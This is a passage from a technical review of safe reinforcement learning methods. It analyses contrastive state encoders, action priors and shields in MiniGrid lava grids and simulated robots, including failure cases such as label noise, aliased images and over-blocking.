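A reconstruction loss discourages the encoder from collapsing each class to a single embedding. A decoder that receives only two different embeddings can produce only two different images, so it will reconstruct most observations badly. This loss conflicts with the contrastive loss, which favours identical embeddings within a class, but the conflict can be mild. Two safe observations whose embeddings are 0.1 apart add only 0.01 to the contrastive loss, and a decoder may be able to tell them apart at that distance.

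An encoder can also collapse completely and give every input the same embedding. In *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026), a robot policy adapts to doors after seeing the outcomes of its attempts. Without the reconstruction loss, the encoder mapped every outcome to almost the same vector. The policy still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 61% without adaptation, and on another set of tasks the encoder did not need reconstruction. The encoder's loss during adaptation had no term that penalised a constant embedding. Doan and colleagues train their encoder with such a term, so it depends less on reconstruction to prevent total collapse.

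Reconstruction treats every pixel as equally important, which is a drawback here. When the agent turns to face lava, only the cell it occupies changes, one of 81, or 1.2% of the image. A harmless step across open floor changes two cells. By this measure, two safe images can differ more than a safe image and an undesirable one. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this as a common failure of reconstruction, in which the encoder may preserve useless details if the relevant features fill only a small part of a distracting image. Islam and Huber (2026), in *TaskSense*, make the same criticism of models that reconstruct the complete image, but note that rewards alone are a much weaker training signal and often fail to produce a rich enough embedding. Their own model reconstructs only the regions it has learned to attend to.

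The lava grid is easy to reconstruct because the encoder only has to capture the lava stream, its crossing point, the goal and the agent, and 50 numbers are probably ample for that. In a street scene, encoding the changing trees and shadows would leave much less room for the details that safety depends on.

Experiments elsewhere give no simple rule for how much weight reconstruction should have. In *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026), replacing the method's own objective with reconstruction substantially lowered average performance, but the score barely changed on one simulated running task and rose on a walking task. The paper leaves open when reconstruction remains competitive. *Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions* (2025) added a reconstruction loss while pre-training an encoder for video games, where useful details are scattered across the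 screen. The added loss improved performance as long as its weight was not too large.

Another option is to apply the two losses in different places. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang et al., 2025) does this for an encoder of driving behaviour, and uses it to choose realistic dangerous manoeuvres for testing self-driving software. The encoder turns the path of a vehicle and its surrounding traffic into 256 numbers, from which a decoder reconstructs the path. An extra layer then reduces these to 16 numbers, and the contrastive loss compares only those. The extra layer can bring behaviours of the same class close together without forcing the 256 numbers to lose details the decoder needs. This only reduces the conflict between the losses, because the contrastive loss still affects the main encoder during the first stage of training.

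Stoler and colleagues' results also show why a plot of embeddings is weak evidence. They saw no clear arrangement by safety in the plot until they added contrastive training, which gave increasingly distinct clusters. But when they trained a simple linear classifier to predict from an embedding whether a behaviour was safe, neutral or unsafe, contrastive training raised its accuracy only from 44.1% to 46.8%, where guessing would be right about a third of the time. When they used the embeddings to select training scenarios, driving agents' success rate rose more, from 33.9% without contrastive training to 42.8% with both stages of it. The plot from S9N1 likewise shows that the classes separated in the training environment, but it does not give an error rate.

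### Labels from outcomes or from the definition

The contrastive loss can separate undesirable states from safe ones only if the labels distinguish them. Doan and colleagues label an observation with a safety value "obtained in the next step". This could mean that the value records what happened after the action the agent took, or that it follows their definition and records whether any available action could have led to a violation. They also mention reusing knowledge from related environments, which might supply the second kind of label. What follows is an interpretation of the paper that considers the case where the labels record only outcomes.

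Suppose the agent faces lava and picks one of its three actions at random. It steps into the lava on one visit in three, and the observation then gets the label "unsafe". On the other two visits it turns away, and the same image gets the label "safe". A state that really is safe always gets the label "safe". If we pair an image of the undesirable state with an image of the safe one, their labels therefore differ only a third of the time. For a squared distance $x$ of at most 10, the average cost of the pair is

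$$\tfrac13(10 - x) + \tfrac23 x = \tfrac{10}{3} + \tfrac{x}{3}.$$

This is smallest when $x$ is 0, so the loss would pull the undesirable image towards the safe one, the opposite of its purpose. In general, if the labels differ on a share $q$ of the pairings, the average loss is $10q + (1-2q)x$, which pushes the images apart only if $q$ is above one half.

The older loss of Hadsell and colleagues is more robust to such labels. For the same pair on its own, the average loss is lowest at a distance of $qm$, which is about 1.05 when $q$ is a third and the margin is 3.16. The embeddings would end up closer than intended but would not coincide.

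Labels based on outcomes also become less accurate as the agent improves. If it steps into the lava on only one of every 100 visits to a dangerous state, the state is labeled "safe" on the other 99. A safety check that blocks the step would also cause the state to be labeled "safe", because no violation would follow.

How the trainer selects pairs can make up for much of this. Chopra and colleagues' larger dataset had 71,628 matching pairs of photographs and about 11 million non-matching pairs, but they trained on 140,000 pairs split evenly. In the lava grid, only 2.7% of observations are labelled unsafe if the agent visits all 172 states equally often and acts at random. A trainer could instead draw each member of a pair with equal probability from the observations labelled unsafe or from those labelled safe. About 95% of the pairings between an undesirable image and a safe one would then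 have different labels, and the loss would push them apart. Doan and colleagues store unsafe experience in a separate buffer, which would make this selection easy. The clear separation in their plot suggests that either their labels or their selection of pairs avoided the problem, but it does not show which.

Labels computed from the definition need no such correction. An image of the agent facing lava is undesirable whatever the agent does next. In MiniGrid, a program can label the image by checking the cell in front of the agent. Outside a simulator, that information is rarely available.

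Without that information, the trainer could combine repeated visits to the same image and label it "undesirable" if at least one visit was followed by a violation. For an agent that acts at random in front of lava, ten visits reveal the danger with 98% probability. This method needs images to repeat exactly, which is normal in a grid world but almost never happens with a camera. It also requires at least one real violation for each dangerous image, so it suits a simulator much better than a machine that can break.

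For each vehicle in a large set of driving records, Stoler and colleagues calculate one danger score for its actual path and another for an imagined path on which it continues in its lane at constant speed. They label the behaviour "safe" if the actual path was clearly less dangerous, "unsafe" if it was clearly more dangerous, and "neutral" otherwise. These labels measure whether the driver made the situation better or worse. An agent that turned away from lava at the last moment would be labelled "safe", even though it had been in an undesirable state. The same comparison could help to find undesirable states, but it would have to label the situation before the manoeuvre instead of the manoeuvre itself.

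Another option is to label each observation-action pair. In the lava grid, moving forward when facing lava always leads to a violation and turning never does, so outcome labels for these pairs would not contradict each other. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* trains a classifier on state-action pairs in this way.

### Identical images with opposite labels

With outcome labels, the same image can have opposite labels even though the agent sees the whole grid. Aliased states, which produce the same image, can also lead to opposite labels even when every label is correct, because one state is undesirable and the other is safe. In both cases, the contrastive loss penalizes the encoder for not separating two identical images.

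The encoder cannot separate two identical images with opposite labels, because it gives both the same embedding. $D$ is therefore 0, and the pair's loss is the full margin of 10. Any change to the network moves both embeddings by the same amount, so the distance stays at 0 and the pair contributes no gradient. The loss of Hadsell and colleagues has the same problem with identical images, even though it pushes embeddings apart strongly at short distances. If the agent acts at random in front of lava and observations are labelled by outcome, two visits to the same state have opposite labels with a probability of 4/9. The average loss on pairs of these repeated images then stays at about 4.4, however long the training lasts.

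An aliased image still affects training when it is paired with other images. Suppose it comes from an undesirable state on a share $p$ of visits and the other observations already form two clusters, one for each class. With correct labels and random pairs, placing the image in the safe cluster gives an average loss of $10p$ per pair, and placing it in the undesirable cluster gives $10(1-p)$. Training therefore places the image with whichever class produces it more often. In the maze with three identical passages, where $p$ was 2/3, the image joins the undesirable cluster and the check raises a false alarm in the middle passage.

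If $p$ is below one half, the image joins the safe cluster, and the check misses every dangerous visit. A designer who fears missed dangers more than false alarms would want a lower threshold, but the contrastive loss does not represent this preference. Balanced selection lowers the threshold from one half to the overall share of unsafe labels in the data. That share depends on how often the agent was in danger during data collection, so it may be well above or below the threshold the designer wants. The trainer can adjust the proportions further, but this causes more false alarms for every aliased image.

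Reconstruction cannot separate aliased states either, because the decoder has to reproduce the same image for both, and a single embedding is enough for that.

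## How does the encoder steer exploration, and does it help?

Doan and colleagues use the encoder to decide when a safety critic should check the agent's proposed action. The encoder itself does not block actions. Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues introduced the critic earlier, in *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where it checks exploratory actions in every state.

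### Learning from old tasks what to avoid

Some actions are bad whatever the agent is trying to do. A robot that has learned to reach four places in a building has learned four times not to drive into walls, and it should not have to learn this again for a fifth. Karimpanal and colleagues assume that the tasks share the same states, actions and transitions and differ only in their rewards. They also assume that the agent has a nearly optimal value function $Q_i$ for each of $N$ old tasks. For each task they calculate how much worse an action is than the best one available, relative to the value of the best one:

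$$w_i(s,a) = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_i(s,a)}{M_i(s)} \right|,$$

where $M_i(s)$ is the highest value that $Q_i$ gives to any action in state $s$.

*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to help select the experiences an agent learns from, reports action values for a lava grid that can illustrate the undesirability $w$. After 200,000 training steps, in a state just before the agent stepped into lava, the fatal action had a value of −0.007 and the best action 0.760. The fatal action's $w$ is therefore about 1. A harmless action with a value of 0.75 in the same state would have a $w$ of about 0.01.

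The prior should cover only actions that are bad in all the old tasks. To test for this, Karimpanal and colleagues turn the $N$ values $w_i$ into shares that add up to 1, $w'_i = e^{w_i} / \sum_j e^{w_j}$, and calculate the entropy of these shares, scaled to equal 1 when all the shares are the same. They select the action if this entropy times the average of the $w_i$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

This test can select an action as consistently bad even when it is the best choice in most tasks. Suppose an action is fatal in one of four tasks ($w = 1$) and the best choice in the other three ($w = 0$). The shares are 0.48 for the first task and 0.17 for each of the others, and the entropy is still 0.91. Multiplying the entropy by the average $w$ of 0.25 gives 0.23, so the test selects this action when $t$ is 0.1. Karimpanal and colleagues set $t$ to 0.35, 0.25 and 0.1 in their three test environments,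 and Doan and colleagues set it to 0.1.

The agent then learns a prior, $Q_P$, which is a new value function for an imaginary task of avoiding the selected actions. Learning it requires a reward for each selected action, which Karimpanal and colleagues recover from the old value functions. An optimal value function satisfies $Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ when $a$ leads to $s'$, so subtracting the last term from $Q(s,a)$ gives $r$. The pseudo-reward for a selected action is the average of the $N$ recovered rewards, weighted by the shares $w'_i$ and limited to between −1 and 1. All other actions get zero. The agent can learn $Q_P$ from whatever experience it gathers on another task, so the prior requires no extra steps in the environment.

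In Karimpanal and colleagues' first environment, bumping into an obstacle costs 1 point, so the recovered reward is clearly negative. In the lava grids, stepping into lava earns 0, the same as an ordinary step. If the programmer gives the state after a violation a value of zero, as is usual, the recovered reward is also about zero, and the prior contains no information about lava. The agent with priors did avoid lava in Doan and colleagues' experiment, so something must have produced a negative signal. The old networks may have done so by returning a positive value for an image of the agent standing in lava, which they never learned to evaluate. Anyone who reuses the method where violations carry no penalty should check how it values the state after a violation.

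### A rule that almost always blocks something

Karimpanal and colleagues compare the $Q_P$ value of each exploratory action the agent proposes with the average over all actions in that state. If the value is below the average, then with probability $\rho$ the agent instead picks at random from the actions at or above the average. They set $\rho$ to 0.95 rather than 1 because Q-learning converges only if the agent can still try every action.

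The rule works well in front of lava. If the prior gives both turns a value of 0 and "forward" a value of −1, the average is −0.33 and only "forward" is below it. But if the values in a safe state are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, the average is 0.89, so the rule flags the last action although all three are harmless. The rule flags at least one action unless all the values are equal, which may happen in a table of exact values but hardly ever in a neural network's output. The rule can also be too lenient. With values of −1, −0.3 and 0, the average is −0.43, so the second action passes even if it is dangerous.

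Karimpanal and colleagues knew that the choice of threshold matters. They chose the average so that the agent would explore with better-than-average actions, and they note that a much higher threshold would restrict exploration, while a much lower one would give little protection. They also derived how much protection to expect. Let $|A|$ be the number of actions, $U$ the number of unsafe ones, and $C$ the correctness of the prior, which is 1 if it never lets an unsafe action pass. Compared with ε-greedy exploration, the probability of an unsafe exploratory action is multiplied by

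$$1 - \frac{\rho\,(|A|\,C - U)}{|A| - U}.$$

When an agent faces lava and one of its three actions is unsafe, this factor is 0.05 if $C$ is 1 and 0.19 if $C$ is 0.9. $C$ is meant to reflect only dangers that the prior misses. Karimpanal and colleagues say false alarms would "simply slow down learning".

In a lava grid, an agent that learns slowly enough never reaches the goal. Suppose the prior gives "forward" the lowest value in every state. A network could plausibly make this mistake, because only moving forward can lead into lava. An agent exploring at random then moves forward on one step in 60 instead of one in three. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives the time limit for an episode in the S9N1 grid as 324 steps, which allows about five forward moves, but the goal is twelve moves away.

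In the original experiments, by contrast, priors improved both safety and learning. The first environment was a 21-by-24 grid with four old goals and a new fifth one, and most of the actions selected for the prior led to collisions. Over ten trials, agents with the prior hit fewer obstacles and earned more reward from the start. Priors also reduced steps into water in a second grid world and collisions for a simulated robot with continuous movements, though the robot result comes from only three trials. One important difference is that every episode in the first grid started in a random cell, so an agent could see most of the grid even if it moved very little. In the lava grids, the agent always starts in the same corner, and the only reward is at the opposite one.

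A fixed tolerance might have been enough to stop the over-blocking. The rule could flag an action only if it is much worse than the best one, as measured by $w$. The fatal action in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* has a $w$ of about 1 and the worst of the three harmless actions above has 0.02, so any threshold well between them would separate the two cases without an encoder. This would work only if the sizes of the differences in $Q_P$ were reliable, which is uncertain for a prior assembled from several networks. Doan and colleagues instead kept the average and added another check before it.

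### Checking the state before the action

Their method keeps a buffer of 100 embeddings of unsafe observations. At each step it proceeds as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current image $o$ into an embedding $f(o)$.
2. The method draws a batch $b$ of 10 embeddings at random from the buffer and calculates the average distance to them, $d = \frac{1}{|b|}\sum_{z \in b} \lVert f(o) - z \rVert$.
3. If $d$ is 2.5 or more, it treats the state as safe, and the agent carries out its proposed action.
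4. If $d$ is below 2.5, it applies the rule of Karimpanal and colleagues with probability 0.95.

The contrastive loss draws embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes at least 3.16 apart. If training has worked perfectly, $d$ is close to 0 in an undesirable state and at least 3.16 in a safe one, so the threshold of 2.5 separates the two.

Separating the two checks makes sense because an ordinary value function does not reveal an undesirable state. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, the state just before the fatal step had a value of 0.760, since the agent could still turn away and reach the goal. Only the fatal action had a low value. The encoder can identify such states because it learns from safety labels instead of rewards. Once the encoder has identified an undesirable state, the averaging rule is much less of a problem, because the state has an unsafe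 action and that action probably has the lowest value. The rule no longer runs in safe states, so it can't raise false alarms there.

The agent now has full protection only where the encoder and the prior are both right. Suppose the encoder recognises 90% of undesirable states, and the prior flags the unsafe action in 90% of those. With $\rho$ at 0.95, the method blocks 77% of the exploratory steps into lava that the agent proposes, while the prior alone would block 86%. Adding a state check to the same prior can only remove interventions, so it can restore exploration but cannot make any single step safer.

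Averaging the distances can also make an unsafe state pass as safe. Suppose the unsafe embeddings form two equal clusters, 6 apart. A state inside one cluster is at distance 0 from half of the buffer and 6 from the other half. Its average distance is 3, so it passes as safe even though its embedding matches stored unsafe ones. The result also varies between visits because the batch is random. The state passes whenever at least five of the ten drawn embeddings come from the far cluster, which happens on about 63% of visits.

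The contrastive loss penalizes such clusters, because a same-class pair at distance 6 adds 36 to the loss. They are therefore unlikely in S9N1, where Doan and colleagues trained the encoder. They are more likely in the other two test grids, which were not used in training and have more lava streams. According to the Farama Foundation, a stream can run across the room in either direction. The encoder could place images of an agent facing a horizontal stream away from images of an agent facing a vertical one.

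Using the distance to the nearest stored embedding would solve this. That distance is 0 in the example, and calculating 100 distances takes almost no time. But a single mislabelled embedding would then cause false alarms around it, so an average over the nearest few may be better. Doan and colleagues propose learning the threshold instead of fixing it. ADVICE, another shield based on an autoencoder, already adjusts its threshold while the agent trains.

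### Five agents in three lava grids

Doan and colleagues tested the method in LavaCrossing S9N1, S9N2 and S9N3, where the last digit is the number of crossings on the way to the goal. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Each agent trained for 200,000 steps with three random seeds.

All five agents use DQN, a value-learning algorithm. The first is plain DQN. The second and third receive an embedding instead of the image, one from an ordinary autoencoder and the other from a variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to the embedding during training. The fourth has the priors, and the fifth adds the state check to them.

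The agent with priors alone earned no reward in any grid. A heat map of its visits in S9N2 shows it stayed in the safe region around its starting point. With the state check added, the agent visited the whole grid, much as plain DQN did, but entered lava far less often. It earned the highest return in S9N1 and S9N3, although its returns varied widely between runs in S9N2 and S9N3. The three agents without a safety mechanism also learned to reach the goal, but they committed many more violations, and their returns fell as the number of lava streams rose.

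The new method committed more violations than the priors alone. Doan and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because an agent that travels further meets more lava than one that stays in its corner. That is surely part of the reason, but the state check also removes some interventions that the priors would have made, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### What the encoder contributed

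Lowering $\rho$, a much simpler change, might have produced the same ranking of violations. It makes the agent ignore the priors on a random share of steps, regardless of the state. With $\rho$ at 0.5, an agent whose prior always flags "forward" would still move forward on one step in six, or about 54 times per episode. It would probably explore more than the agent with priors alone and commit fewer violations than plain DQN, as the new method did. Doan and colleagues say that the priors fail when the probability of intervention is high, but they report no results for a lower probability.

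The heat map is better evidence for the encoder. It shows that the agent explores about as widely as plain DQN but enters lava much less often, so the priors probably restrain it in the right places. Ignoring the priors at random would weaken protection near lava as much as it relaxed control elsewhere. But the heat map covers only one of the three grids, and the paper does not report how many undesirable states the encoder recognised.

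It is also unclear whether the method needs a contrastive loss. The same labels could train an ordinary classifier to predict the probability that an image shows an undesirable state. It would need no buffer or distance threshold, and the designer could set its cut-off according to how much harm a missed danger would do. A classifier of state-action pairs, like the one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, would also make a separate action check unnecessary. Doan and colleagues did not compare their method with either kind of classifier. The two agents with ordinary autoencoders don't provide this comparison, because they use the embedding to choose actions and have no safety check.

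Three seeds are too few to settle a close comparison. If two agents are equally good, all three runs of the first will beat all three runs of the second by chance once in 20 experiments. The agent with priors got zero return in all three grids, which is too consistent to be chance, but the new method's lead over plain DQN in S9N3 could be due to chance.

The agents with priors also had a head start, because their priors came from agents already trained on four grids, two of which, LavaCrossing S9N1 and S9N2, were also test grids. The plots do not include the violations from that earlier training. Only S9N3 was new to both the priors and the encoder. The other two grids used for the priors have walls where the test grids have lava. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is, whereas walking into lava ends the episode, so the transitions differ, which breaks an assumption of the original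 method. Networks trained on the wall grids have also never seen lava, so their values for a lava image are little more than guesses.

Karimpanal and colleagues found that priors transfer only between similar environments. They altered their first grid in four ways, and starting from the old prior helped in all but one case, where they had moved most obstacles two cells up and two to the right. A new lava layout could be just as large a change. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that LavaCrossing draws a new map at every reset, but Doan and colleagues' heat map marks particular cells as lava, which suggests that they kept each layout fixed. A fixed layout would make both learning and transfer easier.

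The experiment also did not test partial observability, because every image showed the entire grid. Khabibullaev and Dandekar have since trained agents in S9N1 with a view of only seven by seven or five by five cells, using ten seeds for each condition. They did not add a safety check, but tested whether extra rewards for approaching the goal speed up learning. Some of these rewards made the agent less safe. A bonus based on the straight-line distance to the goal more than doubled deaths in lava early in training, and agents learned no faster with it than without a bonus.

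The cause is how such bonuses are calculated. At each step the agent receives $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. To leave the best policy unchanged, $\Phi$ has to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including in lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava therefore earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The difference cancels out over a whole episode, but an agent that has only begun to learn may still respond to the immediate bonus, so making the reward less sparse does not remove the need for a safety check.

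LavaCrossing would not be a hard test for the encoder even if the agent had a narrow view. Whether a state is undesirable depends on whether the cell in front of the agent contains lava, and a single image always shows that cell. A narrow view may still make it harder for the agent to find its way to the goal.

### Shields computed from a model

In a small grid world, a program can calculate what the encoder has to learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a library that computes shields and connects them to standard reinforcement learning tools. It also introduces MiniGridSafe, an extension of MiniGrid with slippery floors and moving adversaries. For each MiniGridSafe grid, the software writes out a complete model of the states and transitions and uses it to calculate the risk of every action in every state. An action's risk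 is the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold $\delta$. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky ones.

In an ordinary lava grid, stepping into lava has a risk of 1 and every other action has a risk of 0, so the shield would block only the "forward" action when the agent faces lava. It would need no training images and would prevent every violation.

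Pranger and Könighofer tested harder cases, with five runs per setting. In one grid, the agent can slip sideways towards lava with probability 0.1. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and committed only a few violations. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but fell into lava throughout training. In the other grid, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield assumed the worst possible adversary and allowed no risk, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Without a shield, it never learned to avoid the adversary.

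A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. An agent that takes 20 actions, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has an 18% chance of at least one disaster. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a shield that tracks a budget, which is the probability of a violation that the agent is still allowed. Before each action, the agent assigns a budget to each state that could follow, and the average of these must not exceed the remaining budget.

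This also resolves the coin-toss example of Heck and colleagues, where a fatal action is available after either result and the designer tolerates a total risk of 0.5. Before the toss, the agent can assign a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, which averages 0.5. It may then take the fatal action after heads but not after tails.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also remove the need to know the transition probabilities. They estimate a range for each probability from recorded data or a simulator, and the shield assumes the worst values within these ranges. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under this assumption. The data must exist before the agent starts to explore, and when there is little of it, the ranges are wide and the shield is strict.

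Collecting the data during training brings back the problem with the priors. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* starts with a list of possible transitions but no probabilities, and recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes. At first nearly every action looks unsafe, so the shield may prevent the agent from gathering the data that would show otherwise. In a grid where the agent must get past a predator, one version almost never left the area around its starting point. The remedy was to let random exploratory actions, about 5% of all steps, bypass the shield. In Scarbro and Mangal's tests with unreliable perception, the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues also left the agent almost completely stuck in one environment and found no safe starting point in another.

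An agent can avoid this kind of paralysis if its check measures danger on an absolute scale. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a cautious backup policy and a limit $d$ on total cost. At each step, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the backup policy. The backup policy takes over only if the sum reaches $d$. For example, if $d$ is 0.1 and no cost has accrued, the agent may take any of three actions with estimated costs of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. A rule based on the average would flag the third. But the method needs a backup policy that is safe from the start and a model that estimates its own uncertainty correctly.

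Model-based shields need the agent's current state as input. TempestPy requires the user to supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the model, except in MiniGridSafe, where observations and states already match. TempestPy also lists every state explicitly, which limits it to small models. For a robot with a camera, the translation function would have to be a learned encoder, and the shield's guarantee would hold only if that encoder identified the state correctly.

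## What other training signals teach an encoder about danger?

The contrastive loss of Doan and colleagues needs only a yes-or-no label for each observation. Such a label doesn't identify the dangerous action or how soon harm could follow, and labels taken from outcomes can contradict each other. To try to fill these gaps, some researchers label each action together with the state in which the agent took it, while others train the encoder to predict how far away the next violation is.

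### Learning risk without calling anything safe

A recorded violation proves that an action was dangerous. An uneventful step does not prove the opposite, because the agent may have been lucky or the harm may have come later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, which dates from 2022, Zhang and Guo avoid the problem by never labelling anything as safe. They train a classifier $F$ to tell apart two sets of state-action pairs. One set comes from runs that ended in a violation and the other from all runs, dangerous or not. If $y = 1$ means that a run leads to a violation, the best possible classifier gives

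$$F(s,a) = \frac{p(s,a \mid y=1)\,p(y=1)}{p(s,a \mid y=1)\,p(y=1) + p(s,a)}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, the numerator equals $p(y=1 \mid s,a)\,p(s,a)$, so the risk of a pair is

$$p(y=1 \mid s,a) = \frac{F(s,a)}{1 - F(s,a)}.$$

A pair that always leads to a violation has an $F$ of 0.5 and therefore a risk of 1. An $F$ of 0.2 means a risk of 0.25. Zhang and Guo cap $F$ at 0.5 so that the risk cannot exceed 1.

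The formula is correct only if training weights the two sets correctly. If 10% of runs end in a violation but the trainer draws equally from both sets, the calculated risk is ten times too high. A pair with a true risk of 5% then appears to have a risk of 50%. Zhang and Guo's algorithm draws from both sets, but they do not give the proportions. The algorithm also stores only the last pair before each violation, although their definition includes every pair in the run. Training on last pairs alone teaches the classifier to predict whether the next step is harmful. Recognizing that a car can no longer brake in time requires predicting eventual harm, which the classifier would learn from whole runs.

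The agent uses the risk in two ways. It subtracts $\lambda$ times the risk from its reward, and it ends the episode early if the risk of its next action exceeds a threshold $\eta$, set to 0.9. To choose $\lambda$, Zhang and Guo assume that the risk rises in a straight line from $p_0$ to 1 over a run of $H$ steps that ends in a violation. It then crosses the threshold after about $T = \frac{\eta - p_0}{1 - p_0} H$ steps, and every such run is worth less than any safe run of the same length if

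$$\lambda > \frac{(1-\gamma^H)(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{\eta\,\gamma^T (1-\gamma^{H-T})}.$$

For a run of 100 steps with $p_0 = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $T$ is 88 and $\lambda$ must be above about 15. The proof assumes that safe runs carry no penalty, so the classifier must give them a risk of zero. Ending an episode early also works best in a simulator, because a real robot that is already tipping over will continue to fall.

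Zhang and Guo tested their method on four simulated robots. Three must not fall over, and the fourth, a humanoid, must keep its head off the ground. They compared the return each method reached for a given number of violations. Theirs did better than the model-based method of Thomas and colleagues on two robots and slightly worse on the other two, where it needed more examples of violations early in training. It clearly outperformed two model-free methods. These results come from three runs per robot.

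### A shield that compares actions with past ones

ADVICE also classifies state-action pairs, but it does label some of them safe. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, label a pair unsafe if the action led straight to a crash, and safe if the action was the first of an episode or led to the goal. They leave all other pairs out of the training data.

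If reaching the goal ends an episode, each episode provides at most two labelled pairs. A thousand episodes of up to 1,000 steps each can contain a million actions but no more than 2,000 labels. The contrastive loss compares labelled examples two at a time, so it still has up to two million comparisons. A drawback is that the labelled data contain no near misses, because an action that takes the agent close past an obstacle without touching it gets no label. The safe examples all come from starts and goals, so the encoder has to interpolate the boundary between safe and undesirable states.

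The encoder reduces the sensor readings and the proposed action to only two numbers. Its contrastive loss has the same form as that of Doan and colleagues, including the weak push between embeddings that nearly coincide, and a reconstruction loss accompanies it. The shield then works as follows:

1. It encodes the current readings with the proposed action and finds the five nearest embeddings in the training data.
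2. It allows the action if at least $K$ of these five have the label "safe". $K$ starts at 4.
3. Otherwise it divides the range of each control into a few settings and tests every combination. Among those that pass, it picks the one with the highest $Q$ value.
4. If no combination passes, the agent carries out its original action.

The last rule means that the shield offers no protection in the situations where every option looks dangerous.

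The shield also adapts $K$, between 3 and 5, after each episode. Let $\mu_r$ be the share of the last 3 episodes that ended in a crash, $\mu_d$ the share of the last 25, and $\sigma_d = \sqrt{\mu_d(1-\mu_d)}$. $K$ rises by 1 if $\mu_r > \mu_d + \sigma_d$ and falls by 1 if $\mu_r < \mu_d - \sigma_d$. If the agent crashes for the first time in 25 episodes, $\mu_r$ is 0.33 and $\mu_d + \sigma_d$ is 0.24, so the shield becomes stricter. A second crash ten episodes later does not raise $K$, because $\mu_d + \sigma_d$ is then 0.35.

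Under this formula the shield would hardly ever relax, because the lower limit is above zero only if more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a crash. Yet Bethell and colleagues report long periods with $K$ at 3 in runs with only 50 to 58 crashes per 1,000 episodes. In their worked example, $K$ falls when the recent share merely equals the lower limit, so their program probably differs from the formula. Changing the lengths of the two windows affected how often $K$ moved but had little effect on the number of crashes. The level of $K$ mattered more, with higher values leading to fewer crashes but also less reward.

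### What ADVICE needs before it can protect

The shield needs data to compare actions with, so the agent first trains for 1,000 episodes without protection. Starting the shield earlier avoids some of the crashes in this period, but the encoder has fewer examples to learn from and the shield prevents fewer crashes later.

In the version published in 2025, Bethell and colleagues claim that ADVICE has about 50% fewer violations than competing methods. The main plots include only violations from episode 1,000 onwards, when ADVICE's shield is on. If a competitor crashes at a constant rate, and ADVICE matches that rate before episode 1,000 and halves it afterwards, ADVICE's total over all 2,000 episodes is only 25% lower. Bethell and colleagues say ADVICE still ends with fewer violations than a method that penalises them from the first episode.

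Bethell and colleagues tested their shield on a simulated car that navigates among obstacles, with five runs for each task. One competing shield stored every fatal state-action pair and blocked any action within 0.1 of a stored pair. It never intervened, because the car almost never received the same 32 or so readings twice. Unlike a list, an encoder can generalise from one crash to similar situations. A learned safety critic reduced crashes only slightly, which Bethell and colleagues attribute to the small number of violations available for training it.

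The car with ADVICE took longer routes around the obstacles and earned less reward, but it came close to the other methods when the time limit doubled. Training took 12 to 24 hours per run instead of 3 to 5. A shield trained on one task cut crashes by more than half on a similar one, so a new task may not always need its own unprotected phase.

Bethell and colleagues prove that the shield misjudges a new pair with probability at most $e^{-\gamma^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest distance between a safe and an unsafe embedding in the training data and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of random noise. The proof assumes that, apart from this noise, a new pair is closer to its own class by $\gamma$, so it does not cover situations unlike those in the training data. If identical inputs have opposite labels, $\gamma$ is 0 and the bound is 1, which is uninformative.

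### Predicting how close a violation is

A graded target can use the many steps that ADVICE discards. Cen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility Consistent Representation Learning for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train an encoder to predict a feasibility score,

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the cost $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Despite its name, a high score means danger. If the first violation comes $k$ steps later, a run contributes $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 1 for an immediate violation, 0.90 for one 10 steps away and 0.37 for one 100 steps away.

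The usual alternative is to predict the discounted sum of all future costs. Cen and colleagues prove that, along any recorded run, their score changes no more from step to step than this sum, and they argue that this makes the score easier to learn. Part of the difference is due to scale. Suppose an agent enters a hazard after 5 steps, stays for 20 and leaves for good. The sum rises from 17.3 to 18.2 and then falls to 0, while the score rises from 0.95 to 1 and then falls to 0. Once divided by 18.2, the sum changes by the same total amount as the score. A navigation task provides better evidence that the score is easier to learn. Cen and colleagues rescaled and plotted the estimates of both, and the score estimates were much less noisy and matched the hazardous areas more closely.

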